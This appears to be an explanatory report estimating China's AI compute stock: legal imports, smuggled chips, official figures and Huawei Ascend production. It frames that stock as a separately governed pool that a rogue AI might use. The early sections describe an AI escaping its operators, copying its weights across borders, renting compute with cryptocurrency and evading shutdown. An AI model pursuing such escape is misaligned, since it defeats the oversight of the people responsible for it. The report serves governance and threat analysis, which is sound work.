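# China's AI compute as a separately governed pool, and whether a rogue AI could use it

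## What is a separately governed pool of AI compute?

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The authorities of the country where a data centre is located can inspect it, decide who may use it and switch it off. A separately governed pool is the compute under one country's authorities. China's pool holds about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and the American pool holds 72%, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese law governs China's pool, and foreign governments can't enforce their own rules there.

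Separate governance matters most if an AI system escapes its operators and keeps running on machines they don't control. An obvious response would be to find those machines, cut their power or network connection, and stop the system from renting more. That works only where someone can give the order and other people will carry it out. An American official can call an American cloud company with such an order, but can't expect staff at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia to follow it.

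### What the chips do, and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Modern AI models consist mostly of that arithmetic, and ordinary processors do it too slowly. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 when it came out. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

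Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs are good. Running the model, called inference, means feeding new inputs through the finished weights to get answers or actions. Training takes far more chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, and the number needed to run it at only a few, in a single cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, allow for perhaps a few dozen to run one.

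Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold such a model. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, so eight can hold it, and one common type of server contains eight chips. The model also needs some working memory, and the leading companies' closed models may well be bigger, but keeping one copy of an escaped AI running still takes only a few servers rather than a giant data centre.

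One copy of an AI amounts to only one worker. Running thousands of copies, or training a successor, would take proportionally more chips. The size of a pool therefore matters, and analysts need a common unit to measure it because a pool contains many kinds of chip.

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for both training and inference.

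The H100e unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them. It also ignores memory, so an H200 counts about the same as an H100 despite having three quarters more. Memory may be what determines whether an escaped AI can run on a given set of chips, so H100e totals are useful for comparing countries' stocks but a poor guide to how many places such an AI could run.

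### Governing AI through its hardware

Compute governance means steering AI through its chips. Sastry and colleagues divide its functions into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is knowing who has chips and what they do with them. Governments could get it from a chip registry, from compulsory reports by cloud companies, or from monitoring that reveals the type of work without exposing the customer's data. The United States tried some of this in October 2023, when an executive order required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and owners of very large clusters to report their locations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes monitoring software that told AI training apart from other computing with 95% accuracy when customers cooperated, but nobody has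 tested it systematically against people trying to hide, as a rogue AI would be. A rogue AI would also mostly be running rather than training. Most AI chips are already used for running models, a task called inference, which Amazon's cloud division has estimated makes up 90% of its machine-learning work.

Allocation is deciding who gets compute, for example by subsidizing university researchers or banning chip sales to a rival country. Enforcement is making people stop when they break the rules. For enforcement, Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can be wired together, and chips that need the consent of several parties before they start a risky job. They also describe a case much closer to the emergency above, in which regulators trace harmful outputs to a model and get the compute provider to shut it down at once.

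Why chips, and why not data or algorithms? Because anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, while a chip is a physical thing in one place. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties:

- Large clusters are *detectable*. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it fills an industrial building.
- Chips are *excludable*. Whoever has the chip can keep others off it, in the last resort by unplugging it, and can throw out a hacker after noticing the intrusion.
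- Compute is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications.
- *Few firms* make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds and with high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from three suppliers.

These properties are not equally useful to a foreign government. A satellite can photograph a data centre in any country, though the photograph won't show which models are running inside, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined owner might build underground. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from trade records and power supply. Because few companies make the chips, those companies' home governments have leverage, but mainly until the chips are delivered. Excludability, which an emergency shutdown depends on, doesn't extend across the border at all, because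 a machine can be unplugged only by whoever has it or on the orders of the police and ministries with authority over that person.

### Denying compute to a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and is no longer under their control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) has a similar definition and adds that an AI that obtains cryptocurrency can exchange it for other things, including compute. Denial means keeping a rogue AI from obtaining compute, or taking away what it already has.

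Denial matters so much because the usual alternatives look weak. States restrain one another, and criminals, largely by threats. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on an AI that can replicate and secure its own compute, because it may not weigh threats the way a government does. A state can't fine or jail such an AI, but it can remove the hardware the AI runs on.

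Suppose two pools have separate authorities, and those of the first find a rogue AI and shut down every machine it occupies there. If the AI has already copied itself into the second pool, it could keep working, earn or steal money, and try the first pool again later. Copying one terabyte takes only a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit line. Nobody could be sure afterwards that the last copy was gone, since, as Barnett points out, verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. Denying a rogue AI compute therefore requires every large pool to be covered by somebody who is able and willing to act, unless the uncovered ones are too small or too hard to use.

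How much compute a pool must hold to matter depends on what a rogue AI wants to do with it. Keeping a single copy running takes only a few servers, and every country has that many. Training a successor would take tens of thousands of chips working together, which rules out most countries. Barnett argues that the absolute quantity of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world total, because the untracked chips may be enough for a dangerous project however much the authorities control elsewhere. Barnett thinks the world could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, but not if they held enough hardware. China's tenth of the world total is large enough by any of these measures. If it is harmless without foreign supervision, the reason must be that a rogue AI would find it too hard to use or that the Chinese authorities would supervise it themselves.

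Partial coverage is still useful, though. An AI shut out of nine tenths of the world's compute has fewer places to hide and can run fewer copies, and its pursuers can concentrate on what remains. That helps a lot in slowing the AI down, but much less in eliminating it, and the fallback measures are extreme. Barnett cites a RAND report on options such as knocking out electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be sure to work.

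Some researchers want governments to prepare in advance for an orderly shutdown of dangerous AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI activity on demand, with the world's governments coordinating. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards human extinction as the default result of building superhuman AI soon, but they say people who don't share that view can still want the switch. Its main purpose is to stop companies and states from developing dangerous systems. Finding and stopping a program that has already escaped is a different task, but it would require much the same things, above all knowledge of where the chips are and people in each country with the authority to turn them off.

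### How Washington has tried to limit the Chinese pool

The United States has changed its chip controls several times. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which required suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology. The first broad rule on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, barred sales of the most capable ones to Chinese buyers and restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with compliant versions, the A800 and H800, but an update on 17 October 2023 banned those too. Nvidia introduced a heavily downgraded chip, the H20, in February 2024 and sold it until April 2025, when Washington imposed a licence requirement that Epoch AI counts as a ban. Washington partly eased the restriction later that year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, moved the much stronger H200 from near-automatic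 refusal to case-by-case review. By May it had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million applied for, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the bureau's own tables marked them as not shipped. In July a US official still described deliveries as a "very small quantity", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under import licences that Beijing grants case by case, but most of the chips Washington had allowed them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, and left Chinese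 data centres out of its sales forecast, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

By late 2026 a chip needed permission from two governments, and it might not arrive even with both. The controls on equipment and memory had also pushed Huawei into building its Ascend accelerators through its own manufacturing chain. Critics say the policy speeds up China's move towards independence and so uses up the leverage the policy relies on. Defenders reply that China was working towards independence long before 2022. Both can be right, and either way the Chinese pool is becoming more separate. The controls act almost entirely on what enters the pool, and they don't by themselves let US officials check what a delivered chip is running.

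### Barrier or refuge

Two opposite things could follow from this separateness.

Separate governance might keep a rogue AI out of China's compute. A system that escaped from an American company would need an account with a Chinese provider or a way to break in, and the available machines might use Ascend chips, which its software had never run on. The Chinese government also has wide powers over its own networks and no reason to shelter an uninvited American program. If these barriers would keep the system out, China's tenth of AI compute is already protected, even though the US isn't the one protecting it.

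China's separately governed pool of compute might give a rogue AI a place to run. Foreign investigators could trace the program to the border, but would then have to ask the Chinese government for help. That government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether a US warning was true or a pretext for getting Chinese data centres switched off. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, so even a willing government might not know where to look. An AI that escaped from a Chinese developer would avoid the difficulties a foreign AI would face, because it would start inside the pool, on hardware it was already able to use.

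## How much AI compute does China have, and how is it counted?

China had about 2 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 9% of the world total, and smugglers had brought in about a third of it. By late 2026 the stock was probably between 3 and 5 million. Nobody has counted the chips, so researchers estimate the total from sales records, customs data, court cases and assumptions about what they can't see. The evidence for the end of 2025 is consistent with anything from 1.7 to 3 million H100e.

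Published estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%. Most of the disagreement is about what to count.

### What the estimates include

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI counted the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought. It left out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and accelerators made by Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals.

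The 10% in Epoch AI's overview comes from a count, published in October 2026, that starts from customs records and adds the chips China makes. It probably includes some smuggled chips, but not all of them. Smugglers have to deceive the exporting country, but selling the chips is legal inside China, so the importer may well declare them on arrival. Chinese customs can then have a record of a server that the American authorities have lost track of. The count would still miss chips that cross the border hidden or under a false description.

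*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher estimate of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One analyst added up every known source of chips. A second worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got almost the same figure. But about 1 million of the 2.8 million is in data centres outside China, largely in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use it over the internet. That compute matters a great deal when comparing Chinese and American AI companies, but it isn't part of the Chinese pool, because Malaysian police can shut down a data centre in Johor and Chinese police can't. Without it, ChinaTalk's estimate falls to 1.8 million.

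*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) took the 15% figure from older work by Epoch AI, which has since found that China's share is shrinking. Some analysts count known data centres instead of chips, but Chinese owners disclose so little that Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds.

### Where the chips came from

ChinaTalk's count is the most detailed by origin. The table leaves out the rented machines abroad and rounds the figures.

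| Origin | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, bought before the October 2022 controls | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 and H800, sold until October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20, sold until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips, bought legally | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 380,000 | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
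| **Total** | **4.8 million** | **1.8 million** |

The average chip in this stock has less than two fifths of an H100's arithmetic speed. Legal imports are weak mostly because the US government made Nvidia weaken them. The A800 and H800 kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the original chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so the 2022 controls hurt Chinese buyers fairly little. The H20 lost about 85% of its arithmetic speed. Smugglers have no reason to bring in weakened chips, so they could import about as much compute as Nvidia and AMD sold legally, with about a fifth as many chips.

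Excluding smuggled chips, Huawei has supplied more compute than Nvidia, 701,000 H100e compared with about 441,000. Epoch AI, which also excludes them, finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, at least on paper. The other Chinese chips come from at least nine companies. Of these, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head has sold the most, about 470,000 chips, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000.

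H200s are missing from the table because the US only began to allow their sale in December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November 2026. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong that month, waiting for Beijing to approve their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so that approval could add about 600,000 H100e to the mainland's stock.

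### How Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty about how many chips are in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting those that leave legitimate supply chains and by counting those that reach buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

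On the supply side, the researchers listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips, while the two largest make up nine tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's auditors could find only 86,000 of them, and the missing 50,000 count as 111,000 H100e.

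The model then adjusts this total both up and down. It subtracts about a fifth because some allegations are false or exaggerated, and makes further adjustments case by case. For example, the Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but prosecutors also say in it that most of the servers went there. The model therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

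The correction for undetected smuggling is much bigger. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases are about 25% of the total, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If 130,000 H100e from the known cases really arrived, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, about 160,000 at 80%, and 1.3 million at 10%. The model's result for the supply end is similar, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

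The 25% detection rate for chip smuggling is based partly on research on tax evasion, where the rate is 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. Epoch AI argues that chip smugglers are easier to detect than drug smugglers, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can trace that person's earlier deals. That's reasonable, but it only shows that the rate should be higher than for drugs. It doesn't establish 25% specifically, though no one has a better number.

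For the Chinese end, the model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, and 20 to 200 for 2025, when the press published fewer counts. Each dealer is assumed to sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit rises to 40,000 for April to July 2025, after the US had banned the H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so the model scales up the total on the assumption that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

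These calculations run as a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from its assumed range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. Averaging the two ends, with more weight on the supply end, gives a final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates gives a tighter range when their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. But both of these estimates depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. If they all missed some large channel, both estimates are too low, and so is the average.

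### Checks on the smuggling figure

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS 2025). It based this partly on China's long history of smuggling American technology and partly on demand, since only two of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk extended the estimate through 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e.

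Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes more powerful chips. Epoch estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled, compared with ChinaTalk's roughly 380,000. It also assumes that half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which reporting by the *Financial Times* and the Supermicro indictment both support. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

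The agreement between these three estimates isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed its dealer model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number. All three also change a lot as news comes out. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

Trade statistics are more useful as a check because they don't depend on reporters or prosecutors. When goods go from one country to another, both countries should record them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is more than a quarter of the 660,000, through Malaysia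 alone.

Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Customs records put ordinary servers in the same category as AI servers, and trade figures never match perfectly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China, whether or not anyone broke the law. They still think many of these are AI servers, because servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones.

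Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed, but on balance the estimate of 660,000 looks more likely to be too low than too high. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, cites a report that one network connected to a Megaspeed executive moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If the report is right, that network alone moved half as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to all smugglers through 2025. But Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Dropping the Megaspeed case would remove almost 40% of the compute on Epoch AI's list. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

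### Adding up the stock

The different shares are fairly consistent when they count the same things. According to Epoch AI, the alleged smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. Epoch AI also says that its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world total of around 22 million.

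China's 1.2 million H100e are 5.5% of the world's 22 million, which matches the "just over 5%" in the ownership data. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's total to 1.86 million, or 8.5%. That total probably still omits chips from the smaller Chinese chipmakers, since the ownership data leave them out and the two shares match without them. Adding their 200,000 H100e brings China's stock to about 2.1 million, a little over 9% of the world's.

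The low end of the smuggling estimate would put the stock at 1.7 million, or just under 8% of the world total, and the high end would put it at 3 million, or between 13% and 14%. The world total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI pieces it together from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million is close, but it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because much of ChinaTalk's data on Nvidia and Huawei comes from Epoch AI.

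### What changed in 2026

The rest of the world has been buying chips quickly. The compute in AI chips worldwide grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is somewhat slower than the average since 2022, which Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts at 3.3 times a year. At 2.6 times a year, the world's stock would grow from 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 to a little over 50 million by late 2026. In the third quarter, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, about as much as China's entire stock nine months earlier.

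China's own growth is harder to estimate. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, based partly on SemiAnalysis's private data. If these were all H100s, there would be about 1.2 million of them. Blackwells do more arithmetic per watt, so the total could be higher. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts could be as much as 2.1 million H100e. Either number is far above the 660,000 for the end of 2025, and some of the difference must be new smuggling. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect server shipments in the public trade statistics for 2026, many of them direct imports into China. If all of these were AI servers and all of them arrived, they would add up to about 600,000 H100e.

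Adding the estimated 1.2 to 2.1 million smuggled H100e to the legal and domestic stock and the 40,000 H200s gives China a total of 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e, excluding anything its own factories made in 2026. Alternatively, taking 10% of the world total of a little over 50 million gives about 5 million. A fair guess is therefore 3 to 5 million, or 6% to 10% of the world total.

China's future share depends largely on US policy. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, compares American compute with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud companies, the American lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027. If it instead strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead would reach twelvefold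 that year. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from threefold to seventeenfold, depending on US policy and how many chips Chinese factories make.

### The official figure

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for telecoms and data centres, publishes its own statistic for AI compute, which it calls "intelligent computing" capacity and measures in EFLOPS (billion billion operations per second). Capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and 1,882 at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that it reached 2,185 by the end of June, up 177% in a year, and that the ministry wants 9,800 by 2030. The most recent figure, 2,450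 for July, is from the National Data Bureau but was reported by a weaker source, 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*.

Converting these figures into H100s requires knowing which kind of operation the ministry counts. Chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so confusing the two would double or halve the answer. Tao gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS and labels it 16-bit. The ministry is evidently still using 16-bit, because an increase of 177% on 788 is 2,183, almost exactly the figure for June 2026. An H100 performs just under a million billion 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100s. The official stock was therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 2.5 million in July 2026. The target for 2030 is equivalent to about 10 million, a fifth of what the world already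 had in late 2026.

The official figure for the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100e, about half a million below the outside estimate. An obvious possible explanation is that owners of smuggled chips don't report them. Legal and domestic chips alone come to about 1.4 million H100e, which is close to the official figure. But the closeness may be misleading, because the ministry's figure doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by the equivalent of 800,000 H100s. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year. Legal Nvidia sales had stopped by then, and Huawei had needed two years to supply 700,000 H100e, so Chinese factories almost certainly didn't make enough chips in half a year to account for the increase. More likely, the ministry began counting existing machines, or it counts a data centre's capacity when the building opens rather than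 when the chips arrive. Some smuggled chips may also have entered the total.

The ministry's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS can't be meaningfully compared with China's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers. The Top500 ranks scientific machines by their measured speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower than the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. It also includes only machines whose owners submit results, so an ordinary commercial AI data centre would not appear on it. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) makes this comparison and raises the possibility of a vast "dark pool" of compute, though it partly acknowledges the problem.

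### What peak arithmetic gets wrong

Both the H100e and the EFLOPS figures use rated speeds, which are generous for parts of the Chinese stock. Ascend chips make up about a third of the stock, and ChinaTalk calls it an open question how well they and their software perform in practice. If they delivered half their rated speed, China would have about 350,000 fewer H100e. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so large clusters of them may be hard to keep running, though Chinese engineers may be able to repair them. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have already burned out.

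The error for the H20 is larger and in the opposite direction, because the count understates how useful the chip is for running models. Running a large model means repeatedly moving its weights from memory to the processor, so memory speed often limits a chip more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it very fast memory. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. China has about 1.5 million H20s, and counting each as one H100 would raise the country's total from 2.1 million to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents.

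Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this problem. It counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The newest chips account for much of that growth, and China has few of them except through smuggling, so its share of the world's capacity to run AI may be falling faster than its share of H100e. In absolute terms, though, China has so many H20s that an escaped AI that only needed to run would find more usable capacity there than the H100e total suggests.

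## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Together they would equal 880,000 H100e. That would add two fifths to the stock China had at the end of 2025, but it is less than 4% of what Nvidia will make that year. Smaller Chinese chipmakers may add about 200,000 H100e more.

About two thirds of the 1.5 million chips could use Chinese memory. The rest need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea, either from the stockpile Huawei built before the US banned the sales or from smugglers. That stockpile is nearly gone, and the factories that make Huawei's processors seem to have capacity to spare, so the number of good AI chips China makes over the next few years depends mostly on how much HBM it can produce or smuggle.

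### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and memory beside them stores the model's weights and sends those weights to the logic dies.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the logic dies on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. The most advanced factories use ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has never let the company sell to China. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines, which can't draw the smallest features in one exposure. It splits each fine layer into several exposures, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production is 7-nanometre-class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects the gap to stay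 at about twofold until 2030.

Die size matters too, because every wafer has some defects and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of working dies of area *A* (the yield) is *e*<sup>−*DA*</sup>. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two 665 mm² dies, and its successor, the 950, has two of roughly 400 mm². At that defect density, the formula gives yields of about 18% for the larger dies and 35% for the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get around 50 good ones per wafer, compared with about 14 of the larger ones. That is probably why Huawei shrank the die.

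The 70% yield is only an illustration, but it's enough to check whether SMIC can keep up. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail in assembly, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies. At a 70% yield, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. Even if the real yield were a third as high, SMIC could make enough dies. Huawei is also building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

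High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much harder to make. It is a stack of ordinary memory dies (DRAM), ground down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and joined by vertical copper channels. The stack sits beside the logic die on a base layer with thousands of tiny wires, so it can move data far faster than memory on a circuit board. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produces a lot of ordinary memory, but it needs extra equipment to turn that into HBM, and its early yields are low. Patel and colleagues expected it to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, and they estimated this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

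The last step, packaging, puts logic and memory together. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades and are good at it. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work. Each failed package wastes good logic dies and scarce memory.

### Foreign parts in the 2024 and 2025 chips

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on dies obtained from TSMC in breach of US export controls. SMIC was struggling to raise its output, so Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from this source. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. The TSMC dies could therefore have covered every Ascend shipped in both years, with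 some left over for assembly failures, although SMIC did supply some of the dies used.

The memory was foreign too. The US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in all, according to Patel and colleagues. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A teardown of the 910C cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

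By late 2025 the shortage had moved from dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected too little HBM to turn them all into finished chips. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also noted that when Beijing negotiated with Washington over chip controls, it asked for looser rules on HBM, not for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Beijing would presumably have asked for those if it had been short of logic dies.

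### What Huawei can build in 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on how much memory Huawei can get from each source, and assigns that memory to the chip it fits. The table adds a figure in H100e for each group, calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 340,000 |
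| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory, because Huawei is saving HBM for the work that needs it most. A language model first processes the whole request at once, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each piece. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, which generates the answer, has memory that moves 4 terabytes a second.

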